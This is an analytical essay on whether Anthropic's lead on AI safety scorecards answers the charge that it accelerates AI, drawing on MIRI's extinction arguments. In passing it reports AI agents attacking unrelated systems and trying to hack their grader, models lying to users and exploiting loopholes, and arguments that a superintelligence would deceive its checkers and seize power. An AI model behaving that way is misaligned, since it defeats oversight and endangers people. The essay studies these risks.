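# Does being the safest frontier AI company answer the charge of speeding up AI?

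## The company, the charge and the defence

Anthropic is an American AI company best known for its Claude models. Former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. According to Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, it is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose), and its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it is also a frontier developer, which means it trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the time.

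People who compare frontier AI companies on safety usually rank Anthropic first or close to it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave it a C+, the highest grade among nine companies. Some critics think a high ranking doesn't excuse the company, because they believe every frontier developer, even the most careful, makes a catastrophe more likely.

The best known of these critics is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, but within a few years it turned to the problem of making such AI safe. MIRI now regards human extinction as the default outcome and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the safety problem.

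### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI counts as such a risk largely because of how developers make it. They train a modern model on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. The model can be very capable, but its developers have not chosen its goals the way a programmer chooses a line of code, and they cannot yet work out those goals from the numbers with any confidence.

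Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. The hard part is doing this when the system is more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People overseeing a system more competent than themselves would be in the novice's position.

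Alignment can be unsolved even though today's models are helpful most of the time. Developers still lack a training method they can count on to keep working as models become more capable, and a test that would reliably reveal when it had stopped working. A model may pass every test because it has good goals or because it has learned to show testers what they want to see. Anthropic made this point in 2023, adding that telling the two apart would be nearly impossible without looking inside the model.

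Misaligned behaviour already happens on a small scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. The damage was minor, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same disposition. He also lists dangers that don't require misalignment, such as people using an obedient model for cyberattacks or bioterrorism.

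Nobody can calculate how likely the worst outcomes are, so the available figures are personal estimates. Fortune (2026) reports a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced systems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes estimates of 10 and 20 per cent, and some far higher. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. No track record supports these estimates, so it would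 be a mistake to give much weight to the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. But even a 1 per cent chance would leave a serious question about whether anyone should be building such systems.

Acceleration means making more capable AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would, directly or by spurring rivals. This matters because alignment research takes time, and unless it speeds up equally, less of it will be finished by the time it is needed. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems with less and less human work, has made the concern more pressing. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this was starting to happen across the industry, Anthropic included, and that if left unchecked it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

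### Anthropic's founding reasoning

A company that believes all this and trains frontier models anyway owes an explanation, and Anthropic has given roughly the same one for years. The shortest version is in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' character. It calls the company's position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

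Much of the defence depends on the "if". In 2023 Anthropic supported it by arguing that models had improved predictably as developers trained them with more computing power, that the computation going into the largest models was growing about tenfold a year, and that this growth had room to continue because training still cost far less than a big science project such as the Hubble telescope. Several of the company's founders had helped along the trend they were forecasting, since they had worked out this regularity and then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI.

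One of Anthropic's reasons for working at the frontier is safety research. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety techniques work only on large models, and that if large models prove very dangerous, researchers will need such models to demonstrate it. Strictly, this supports having access to frontier models, which is different from building and selling them. The case for doing that is partly financial. In explaining the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps elect its board, Anthropic says that its safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them.

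The company also hopes to push its rivals to adopt better safety practices, through competition it calls a "race to the top". For example, it hoped others would copy its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) explains how this works in hiring. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure. Amodei adds that "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. His account is first-hand, but he has a stake in the matter, and a rival can take an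 interest in a practice without adopting it.

Askell and colleagues write that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over policy as well as industry norms. Amodei names transparency legislation and export controls on chips among the measures that Anthropic and other safety advocates have pushed for, and concedes that they are not enough.

Anthropic saw early that the plan could backfire. In 2023 it wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, and that after training the first Claude in spring 2022 it had put safety research ahead of public release. By November 2026 Amodei was describing "a real tension", in that the race to the top works better if Anthropic leads, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

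Anthropic's reasoning also includes a condition for stopping. It sorted possible futures by how hard alignment turns out to be. Existing techniques nearly suffice if alignment is easy, and a large scientific effort can avert disaster if it is hard but feasible. If the problem is essentially unsolvable, the company's job would be to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions, so that they could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Anthropic said that it should act as though it might be in that last situation until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. MIRI thinks the world is close enough to that situation that everyone should stop now. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe differently. He calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Much of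 the disagreement is about which of these situations the world is in, and what a company may do while it does not know.

### The charge

Critics tend to run several complaints about Anthropic together. There are three, and different evidence bears on each.

One claim is that Anthropic made AI advance faster, either through its own models or by giving competitors and investors a reason to hurry. In spring 2026, Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was giving his own views, accused the company of targeting recursive self-improvement in a way that may take years off the time remaining. In his remark about being ahead, Amodei concedes that Anthropic sped AI up, but he doesn't say by how much. A speed-up of a few weeks would matter far less than one of several years.

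Another complaint is that it is morally wrong to train ever more powerful models before anyone knows how to align them, because this exposes billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. On this view, nobody should be doing it at present, and Anthropic would be wrong to do it even if it hadn't sped up AI at all. The dates of model releases can't settle whether this is right, because that depends on how large the danger is and what could justify imposing it.

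The last concerns Anthropic's reputation for safety, which may draw talented people into building frontier AI who would otherwise have worked on something else, and may calm a public that ought to be alarmed. Bensinger writes that much of effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, functions in practice as a talent pipeline for the company. He also objects to messages that leave people thinking Anthropic has the problem covered. Amodei relies on the same recruiting effect in his own argument, since candidates who come for the safety practices drive his race to the top.

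The evidence on public alarm is mixed. Hubinger's statement was not reassuring, and Amodei has since called publicly for slower progress. Bensinger judges Anthropic by its average statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make each one. By that measure, a researcher's post on X counts for little, however many people read it, and a signed essay by the chief executive counts for more.

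### The defence

The least-bad defence is the claim that a company is justified in developing frontier AI if it is safer than the rivals who would otherwise lead. It also has three parts.

The defence depends on the factual claim that Anthropic is safer than its rivals in ways that affect the risk of catastrophe. Good marks for publishing documents would not be enough to establish that claim.

The defence also requires that a worse company would take Anthropic's place if it left. Otherwise, the comparison with rivals shows little, because the alternative to having a fairly careful developer might be having one fewer developer. Several firms could together replace Anthropic if its customers, computing power and staff moved to the remaining companies. But some of the staff joined because of its safety practices and might refuse to work for a competitor, which would make the replacement partial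 or slower.

Finally, Anthropic's position has to give it influence that outweighs the harm it does. This part of the defence could succeed even if Anthropic has sped up AI, provided that its research, its example and its effect on law reduce the risk by more than the lost time increases it. It is also the hardest part to check, because both effects are very uncertain.

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic write that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They accept that many good and reasonable people disagree with the company's strategy.

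### Three standards

Suppose three takeaways on the same street each serve 1,000 people a week. The cleanest makes 2 customers ill, and the other two make 6 ill each. The health inspector's limit is 1 illness per 1,000 customers.

The relative standard is how a company compares with its competitors, and the cleanest takeaway passes it easily. The absolute standard is a fixed bar that every competitor might fail, and here all three kitchens fail it. On a street where every kitchen was well under the limit, the dirtiest would fail the relative standard but pass the absolute one. The counterfactual standard is how the world with the company compares with the world without it. The figures so far are not enough to apply it, because the answer depends on what the customers and the other cooks would have done. With all three kitchens open, 14 people fall ill each week.

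| Had the cleanest takeaway never opened | Ill each week without it | Ill each week with it | Counterfactual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its customers eat at the rivals, whose hygiene is the same | 18 | 14 | Pass |
| Its customers cook safely at home | 12 | 14 | Fail |
| Its customers eat at the rivals, who are in less of a hurry and make 4 in 1,000 ill | 12 | 14 | Fail |
| Its customers eat at the rivals, who never copy its food thermometers and make 8 in 1,000 ill | 24 | 14 | Pass |

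In the kitchen analogy, rivals rushing because a new competitor has arrived represents the charge of speeding up AI, and rivals copying its thermometers represents the race to the top. Marginal risk is the risk a company adds to what its competitors already impose. If the new kitchen's customers would otherwise have cooked at home, its marginal risk is two illnesses a week. One important difference from the AI industry is that a person who distrusts all three kitchens can stay at home, whereas nobody can opt out of an existential risk.

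Amodei says Anthropic aims to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Bensinger prefers a fixed standard. Writing about how candidly Anthropic warns the public, he grants that it does well for an ordinary corporation and better than OpenAI, but says neither comparison is right for a product that endangers everyone. He recalls a similar comparison from OpenAI's early days, when people at MIRI voiced doubts about it and others told them that supporting it was crucial because the head of DeepMind was untrustworthy.

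## What safety scorecards measure

The usual evidence that Anthropic is safer than its rivals comes from scorecards, in which outside researchers grade companies on their policies, tests and disclosures. The best known is the AI Safety Index, published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. As of early December, the latest edition was Summer 2026, released in July.

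### How the institute arrives at a grade

The index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute chose them mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for each company. An indicator is a single practice or result, such as whether outsiders test a model before release or how the model scores on a benchmark of harmful answers. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, news reports and a 35-question survey that Anthropic and four other companies answered. Collection stopped on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect anything the companies did later.

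The institute sorted the indicators into six domains and sent the evidence to seven outside experts in machine learning and AI policy. Each expert gave a letter grade to each domain they knew about, with no formula for weighting the indicators. One reviewer could therefore treat the lack of a plan for superintelligence as decisive, while another gave generous credit for published research.

The institute converted the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, and a plus or minus changes the number by about 0.3. It averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts for one sixth of that score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

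### Where Anthropic's lead comes from

| Domain (number of indicators) | What it covers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | Tests for dangerous capabilities, in-house and by outsiders | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms (9) | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks (4) | Published policies for managing catastrophic risks | B- | C+ | C |
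| Existential safety (4) | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability (4) | Legal structure and whistleblowing | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing (10) | Openness about models and risks, and conduct towards regulation | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall (37) | Average of the six domains | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Meta came fourth with a D+ (1.32). Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each had a D-, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

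The institute's written findings don't quite match its own table. In the text, OpenAI gets a C+ overall, although its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for that grade. The text also has Anthropic leading five of the six domains and gives C- as the highest grade for existential safety. In the table, the highest grade in that domain is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share. Anthropic may be slightly ahead before rounding, but the institute publishes only letter grades for the domains. The table is more reliable because its overall grades match the scores.

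Converting the letters back into numbers shows where the lead comes from. Anthropic's six grades add up to 15.3 and OpenAI's to 12.6, a difference of 2.7. Governance accounts for 1.0 of that, current harms for 0.7, information sharing for 0.6 and safety frameworks for 0.4. Risk assessment and existential safety contribute nothing. (Dividing these totals by six gives slightly less than the published scores, because the letters round down.)

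The widest gap is in governance, where the indicators have little to do with how a company would control a dangerous model. One of the four concerns legal structure, and the other three concern whistleblowing. Whistleblowers could matter a great deal if a company hid an alarming test result, but a good policy for protecting them doesn't make the model any safer. In information sharing, Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and a description of how it wants its models to behave. This openness helps outsiders check a company's work, but it is only loosely related to what MIRI worries about.

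If every reviewer had given Anthropic an F, or zero, for existential safety, its overall score would have dropped by less than 0.3, to about 2.4. It would still have had a C+ and come first. The overall score therefore isn't much use to a reader who cares mostly about extinction.

The ranking is fairly robust, however. In letter grades, Anthropic matches or beats every rival in all six domains, so no weighting of the domains would put another company ahead. With unrounded scores, another company could come out ahead only if risk assessment, where the institute writes that OpenAI leads, counted for much more than it does now.

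Anthropic's score has also been stable. The Future of Life Institute gave it 2.64 in July 2025 and 2.67 in the next edition, in December 2025. Its rivals have moved closer. Between July 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI rose from 2.10 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01. On existential safety, Anthropic went from D to D+ over the same year, and OpenAI went from F to D+. The institute changed some indicators and panel members between editions, so a change of a few hundredths isn't meaningful, including the 0.03 drop that took OpenAI from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026.

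### An absolute scale that people read as a ranking

Reviewers graded each company against fixed descriptions, not against the other companies. For existential safety, a B requires technical plans likely to prevent a catastrophe. A company gets a C for a basic strategy with few measurable safeguards and a D for a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans. An F means that the company has no credible strategy and "lacks safeguards or increases catastrophic-risk exposure".

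The last few words are close to MIRI's charge against every frontier developer. A reviewer who agreed with MIRI could have used them to fail all nine companies. The averages show that the panel as a whole did not fail the leading three, though a single reviewer might have.

Anthropic received a D+ without having a plan that nearly works. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that it had found no explicit strategy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for ensuring the control or alignment of human-level AI. None of the nine companies had published a plan with numerical limits on the risk of losing control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than the other six because they had done more safety research and had supported outside researchers, which are the subjects of two of the domain's four indicators. By the institute's count, Anthropic had published 46 relevant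 pieces of research since 2023, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28. These counts reflect effort but don't measure whether the research has brought anyone closer to a solution.

Another indicator in the domain covers how a company monitors its own models before release. Anthropic had promised to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, including misbehaviour by AI systems. OpenAI had described a monitor already running on its standard internal coding agents, with a strong model reviewing everything an agent wrote and did. This may help explain why the two companies tied, although the institute doesn't publish reasons for individual grades.

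The previous edition showed the same pattern. Fortune (2025) called the existential-safety row, with its Ds and Fs, perhaps the most glaring part of the results. It quoted Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that the reviewers found it jarring for companies to pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it.

News reports tend to mix absolute grades with rankings. The headline of Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, gave the absolute result, but the story introduced the index as a safety ranking in which Anthropic scored highest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* likewise reported that Anthropic ranked first but received only a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gave the highest grade in its title.

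The Future of Life Institute itself ranks the companies. Its first finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top", and its second is that Meta moved from sixth place to fourth. The institute writes in its short summary that it wants to make safety practices comparable so that companies feel pressure on their reputations. Comparison is a sensible way to create that pressure, but it also gives the top company a ranking to advertise, even when its grade is a C+.

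Some of the reviewers saw this problem. One, writing about risk assessment, thought companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and didn't explain how they chose which risks to test for. The institute's summary links this to "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. People cite this scorecard as evidence of Anthropic's lead, but it includes a warning against making too much of that lead.

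The reviewers also found gaps that even the leaders shared. No company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, which measures how much the model helps people do something harmful. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and the reviewers noted that Anthropic had no independent audit. Companies also did little to examine the risks of using a model internally before its release, when it might already be helping to build its successor.

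The reviewers' remarks on Anthropic were mixed. They judged its safety framework the most detailed of the nine, and one praised its tests for scheming, which is when a model pretends to share its developers' goals while working against them. Another wrote that Anthropic's withdrawal of an earlier commitment to pause had undermined such frameworks across the industry. One reviewer called its plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

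### What the index leaves out

None of the 37 indicators measures how much a company speeds up AI. The two closest are whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether its strategy includes clear criteria for stopping. A company could release new models twice as often and keep all its grades, as long as it tested and documented each model equally well.

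The evidence sheet for existential safety described Anthropic as "arguably" the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, because it had the strongest model and emphasised recursive self-improvement. Several reviewers said Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing towards recursive self-improvement and risking an irreversible loss of control. These concerns may have lowered Anthropic's grade, but outsiders can't tell whether they did or by how much, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

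The index can't apply the counterfactual standard for a similar reason. It describes each company as it is, not what would happen to Anthropic's customers and staff, or to its competitors' sense of urgency, if Anthropic closed. It would also be a poor guide to whether the race to the top works. If OpenAI copied one of Anthropic's safety practices, OpenAI's grade would rise and Anthropic's lead would shrink, although Anthropic would have done some good. The gap has narrowed since July 2025, which could reflect such copying. It could also reflect new laws in California and the European Union that require companies to publish some of the same material, or the institute's own pressure on companies to improve. According to Axios, Tegmark said the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions.

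The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. In its announcement of the results, Tegmark said that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios pointed out that several members of the panel that grades the companies share these concerns, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal. On the index's web page, the institute quotes Krueger calling the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans scandalous.

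A panel like this might grade everyone harshly, so a C+ may not be as bad as it sounds. It is less obvious why it would favour Anthropic over OpenAI. One possible reason is that some indicators reward companies for sharing the institute's outlook. Companies get credit for having leaders who speak publicly about catastrophic risks and for answering the institute's survey. Anthropic does both, whereas Mistral, which came last, plays down the risks and didn't answer the survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to download and adapt, because businesses using those models can add their own safety controls.

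The institute acknowledges other weaknesses. Companies control most of the information it uses, so it often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or does a lot without disclosing it. It can't verify companies' claims and assumes their official reports are true. It knows too little to grade how well they protect their models from theft. Safety culture, meaning whether staff take problems seriously when nobody is watching, may matter a lot but leave few documents.

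The evidence on dangerous-capability tests was also about Claude Opus 4.7, which was not Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The institute describes Anthropic's Mythos as the strongest model then in existence. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so there are reasons to grade the model the public could use. But critics who fear what companies build and run internally would most want to know about Mythos.

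### Whether other scorecards agree

The most detailed alternative comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The score for each criterion ranges from zero, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100 per cent, if nothing could be improved. One researcher initially scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

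Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8.

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI rests on hundreds of judgement calls, so it is effectively a tie. The lead also depends on how the scores are weighted. SaferAI gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (which covers security and safeguards) and governance. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent in these, and OpenAI scored 32, 28, 38 and 35. Without governance, Anthropic would average 29 and OpenAI 33, putting OpenAI ahead. Governance also gave Anthropic its biggest advantage in the AI Safety Index.

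The order changes more further down the ranking. Meta (21 per cent) finished just above Google DeepMind (20), which beats it comfortably on other scorecards. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind uses wording that leaves it free to do as it likes. Their method gives no credit for safety research or for what a company does without promising it. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 per cent. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. That help may have improved the framework, or may only have brought it closer to SaferAI's criteria.

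The scores are also for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with one that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so the 34 per cent score is for a policy no longer in force. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

AI Lab Watch (2025) was a personal project run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries about AI causing an existential catastrophe. He scored AI companies on criteria chosen for their relevance to extreme risks. In July 2025 he gave Anthropic 27 per cent, Google DeepMind 21, OpenAI 17, Meta 5, xAI and Microsoft 3 each, and DeepSeek 1. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are well out of date.

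In Stein-Perlman's breakdown by category, Anthropic earned more than three-quarters of its total from two of the seven categories, risk assessment (44 per cent) and helping safety research (68 per cent). Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic in preventing harm from scheming models (8 per cent against 3), preparing to protect models from the most capable spies (5 against 3), and planning for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon (26 against 14). Combined using Stein-Perlman's own weights, the scores in these three categories are low for both companies, at about 10 per cent for Google DeepMind and about 5 for Anthropic, which had the best overall score. The three categories were picked after seeing the results, so this comparison should not carry much weight, but they are close to what people who fear losing control of AI care about.

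Stein-Perlman didn't put much trust in the scorecard's totals, and wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". When he launched the scorecard, he said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw it mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute.

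| Scorecard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Stelling and colleagues, frameworks only | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 100% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% | 100% |

All three scorecards put Anthropic first and xAI last among these five companies, but they differ on much of the order in between. They also share some material, so their results are not three separate findings in Anthropic's favour. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and evidence on them, from SaferAI, and it built its list of safety research on Stein-Perlman's. Its reviewers gave their own grades, but a mistake or omission in the shared material could still affect more than one scorecard.

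Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is narrower and measures only how open companies are about their models. Among the six companies it scored in 2023, 2024 and 2025, Anthropic rose from fifth to second, behind the Israeli company AI21. OpenAI fell from second to sixth and Meta from first to fifth. Few people would conclude from these transparency rankings that AI21 is the safest AI company, or that Meta was in 2023.

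All of these scorecards rely heavily on what companies write down, but the models themselves can also be tested. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a tracker that found large differences in how models behave when they act as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did worst. Such evidence could show that one company's models are safer in use than another's even if the two companies' policies look much alike.

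### How far the leader is from full marks

A percentage on one of these scorecards is not a probability of safety. When Stein-Perlman launched his site, a reader asked what scores of 100, 50 or 37 per cent would mean. The answer depends on the scorecard. To earn an A in existential safety from the Future of Life Institute, a company needs a comprehensive strategy for keeping AI aligned and under control, backed by evidence and with numerical safeguards. Anthropic is more than two and a half grades below an A.

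Stelling and colleagues give full marks only to a company that promises everything they would expect from a mature, high-risk industry. They call this an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field that is still working out its methods. If the field's youth fully explained the low scores, 34 per cent might be about as high a score as anyone could expect.

They tested this by calculating that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51 per cent. So Anthropic could have raised its score by half by copying commitments other companies had already made. Much of the room for improvement was in governance, where such a company would score 75 per cent to Anthropic's 49. That part of the shortfall is hard to excuse as inexperience. The 49 points between 51 and 100 per cent are for commitments that no company in the study had made,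 and some of those may need research that nobody has done yet.

The industry's weakest areas included some of the most important for existential risk. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Safeguards against losing control of a model were especially underdeveloped, and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of measures they had ready. Several companies also measured their risk relative to their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards slip across the industry.

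Even a company with a perfect score might not be safe. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good, so a company could earn credit for a danger threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It could also follow every procedure that a nuclear plant follows and still lack the kind of well-tested understanding of its models that the plant's engineers have of their reactor.

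## The argument that no frontier developer is safe enough

MIRI's case against Anthropic begins with that gap in understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in a long online supplement that answers readers' questions. The "it" of the title is superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that he means a system that beats any human at every mental task. He imagines the difference between such a system and humans as more like that between an average person and a mouse than that between Einstein and an average person.

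Bourgon is worried about what the companies are trying to build next. He doesn't call today's chatbots existentially dangerous. His argument has three premises: developers can't reliably control what a system pursues, a superhuman system pursuing the wrong things would kill everyone, and the first failure may leave nobody to try again. If all three are true, a careful developer and a careless one lead to nearly the same outcome, and Anthropic's lead on the scorecards hardly matters.

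### Whether developers can choose what a model pursues

Training rewards a model for behaving well in the situations its developers set up. Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour in those situations reveals little about what the model would do elsewhere, because many different inner drives could produce it. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this with human appetite. Our ancestors' tastes led them to eat healthily on the savannah, but the same tastes lead people who can buy Oreos to eat badly. A model might likewise be friendly only while its options resemble those it had in training. A superintelligence could invent technology that gave it options no training situation included.

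Yudkowsky and Soares's example of failed control is Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 the company instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that changing the instructions hadn't fixed the problem, which lay deeper in the model. This is weak evidence about Anthropic, since xAI does badly on every scorecard and a more careful company might have caught the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that companies can train away embarrassing behaviour, but deny that this has much effect on what a system will pursue once it is far more capable.

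Four MIRI researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), give evidence about the whole industry in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They point out that users can still trick the leading models into producing what developers try to prevent, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' best efforts. They reason that companies that can't solve these easier problems probably won't solve the harder ones in time. These failures show that control is poor today, but not that it will stay poor. The researchers believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, but they don't defend that view in full, and offer only general reasons for thinking that success is far from guaranteed.

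Amodei rejects this premise. In his November 2026 essay, he recalls people talking about AI as if building it carried a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the odds depend largely on the builders, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. He says the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can examine its inner workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

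MIRI doesn't think the odds are fixed either. The book's prediction is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, and Bourgon says that building a superintelligence people could steer would be the best thing humanity could do for its future. So the disagreement is about whether the careful choices open to a company today are good enough. Amodei writes in his essay that he believes they can be, but stressing how much depends on seeing inside a model won't persuade a reader who doubts that anyone can yet do it well enough. Amodei has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, which is compatible with his essay if he expects some developers to choose badly, or if he isn't sure the right choices will be available in time.

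Anthropic hopes that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment would also be able to deceive the people checking its work. Developers could keep rejecting its proposals until they received one too complicated for them to find a flaw in, even if it had one. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that researchers can reliably tell good plans from bad ones even now, when humans write all the plans and nobody is trying to fool the researchers.

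Scher and colleagues are less categorical about automated alignment research. They call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, but write that it might work if a company had a detailed plan and acted with much more caution than the field does today. This matters for Anthropic because it suggests that a careful developer might have a better chance of making it work than a careless one.

### Why wrong aims would be fatal

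The second premise rests on the idea that power is useful for almost any purpose. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to a critic of the book, summarises the reasoning. A system with any long-term goal does better if it keeps running, gathers resources and removes threats to itself. Humans use resources and might switch it off, so it has a reason to get rid of them even if it isn't hostile to them. Scher and colleagues add that people might die as a side effect of the system's activities, or be killed to stop them from building a competitor.

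Musk wants an AI that cares about truth above all else. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

The premise also requires that such a system could win a conflict with humans. Bourgon compares this to Europeans arriving with guns among people who had never seen one, where numbers and courage helped little. He expects a superintelligence to be good at strategy, persuasion and manipulation too, so it might not need weapons. Nobody can test this yet, because no such system exists, but it follows fairly naturally from the definition of superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI will level off slightly above human ability has much less reason to accept it.

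Amodei disputed part of this reasoning in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the pessimists assume a model will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models are psychologically complex and pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. Yudkowsky replied that he and Soares use a single goal only because it is easier to explain. He argued that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred such things, would be as deadly as one that wanted only paperclips.

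Yudkowsky's reply deals with the number of goals, but not with the possibility that a model picks up concern for people, among other motives, from human writing and keeps it as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think this concern wouldn't survive, for the reasons behind their first premise. Much of the apparent dispute about whether wrong aims are fatal is therefore about how wrong the aims would be.

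### Whether there would be a second try

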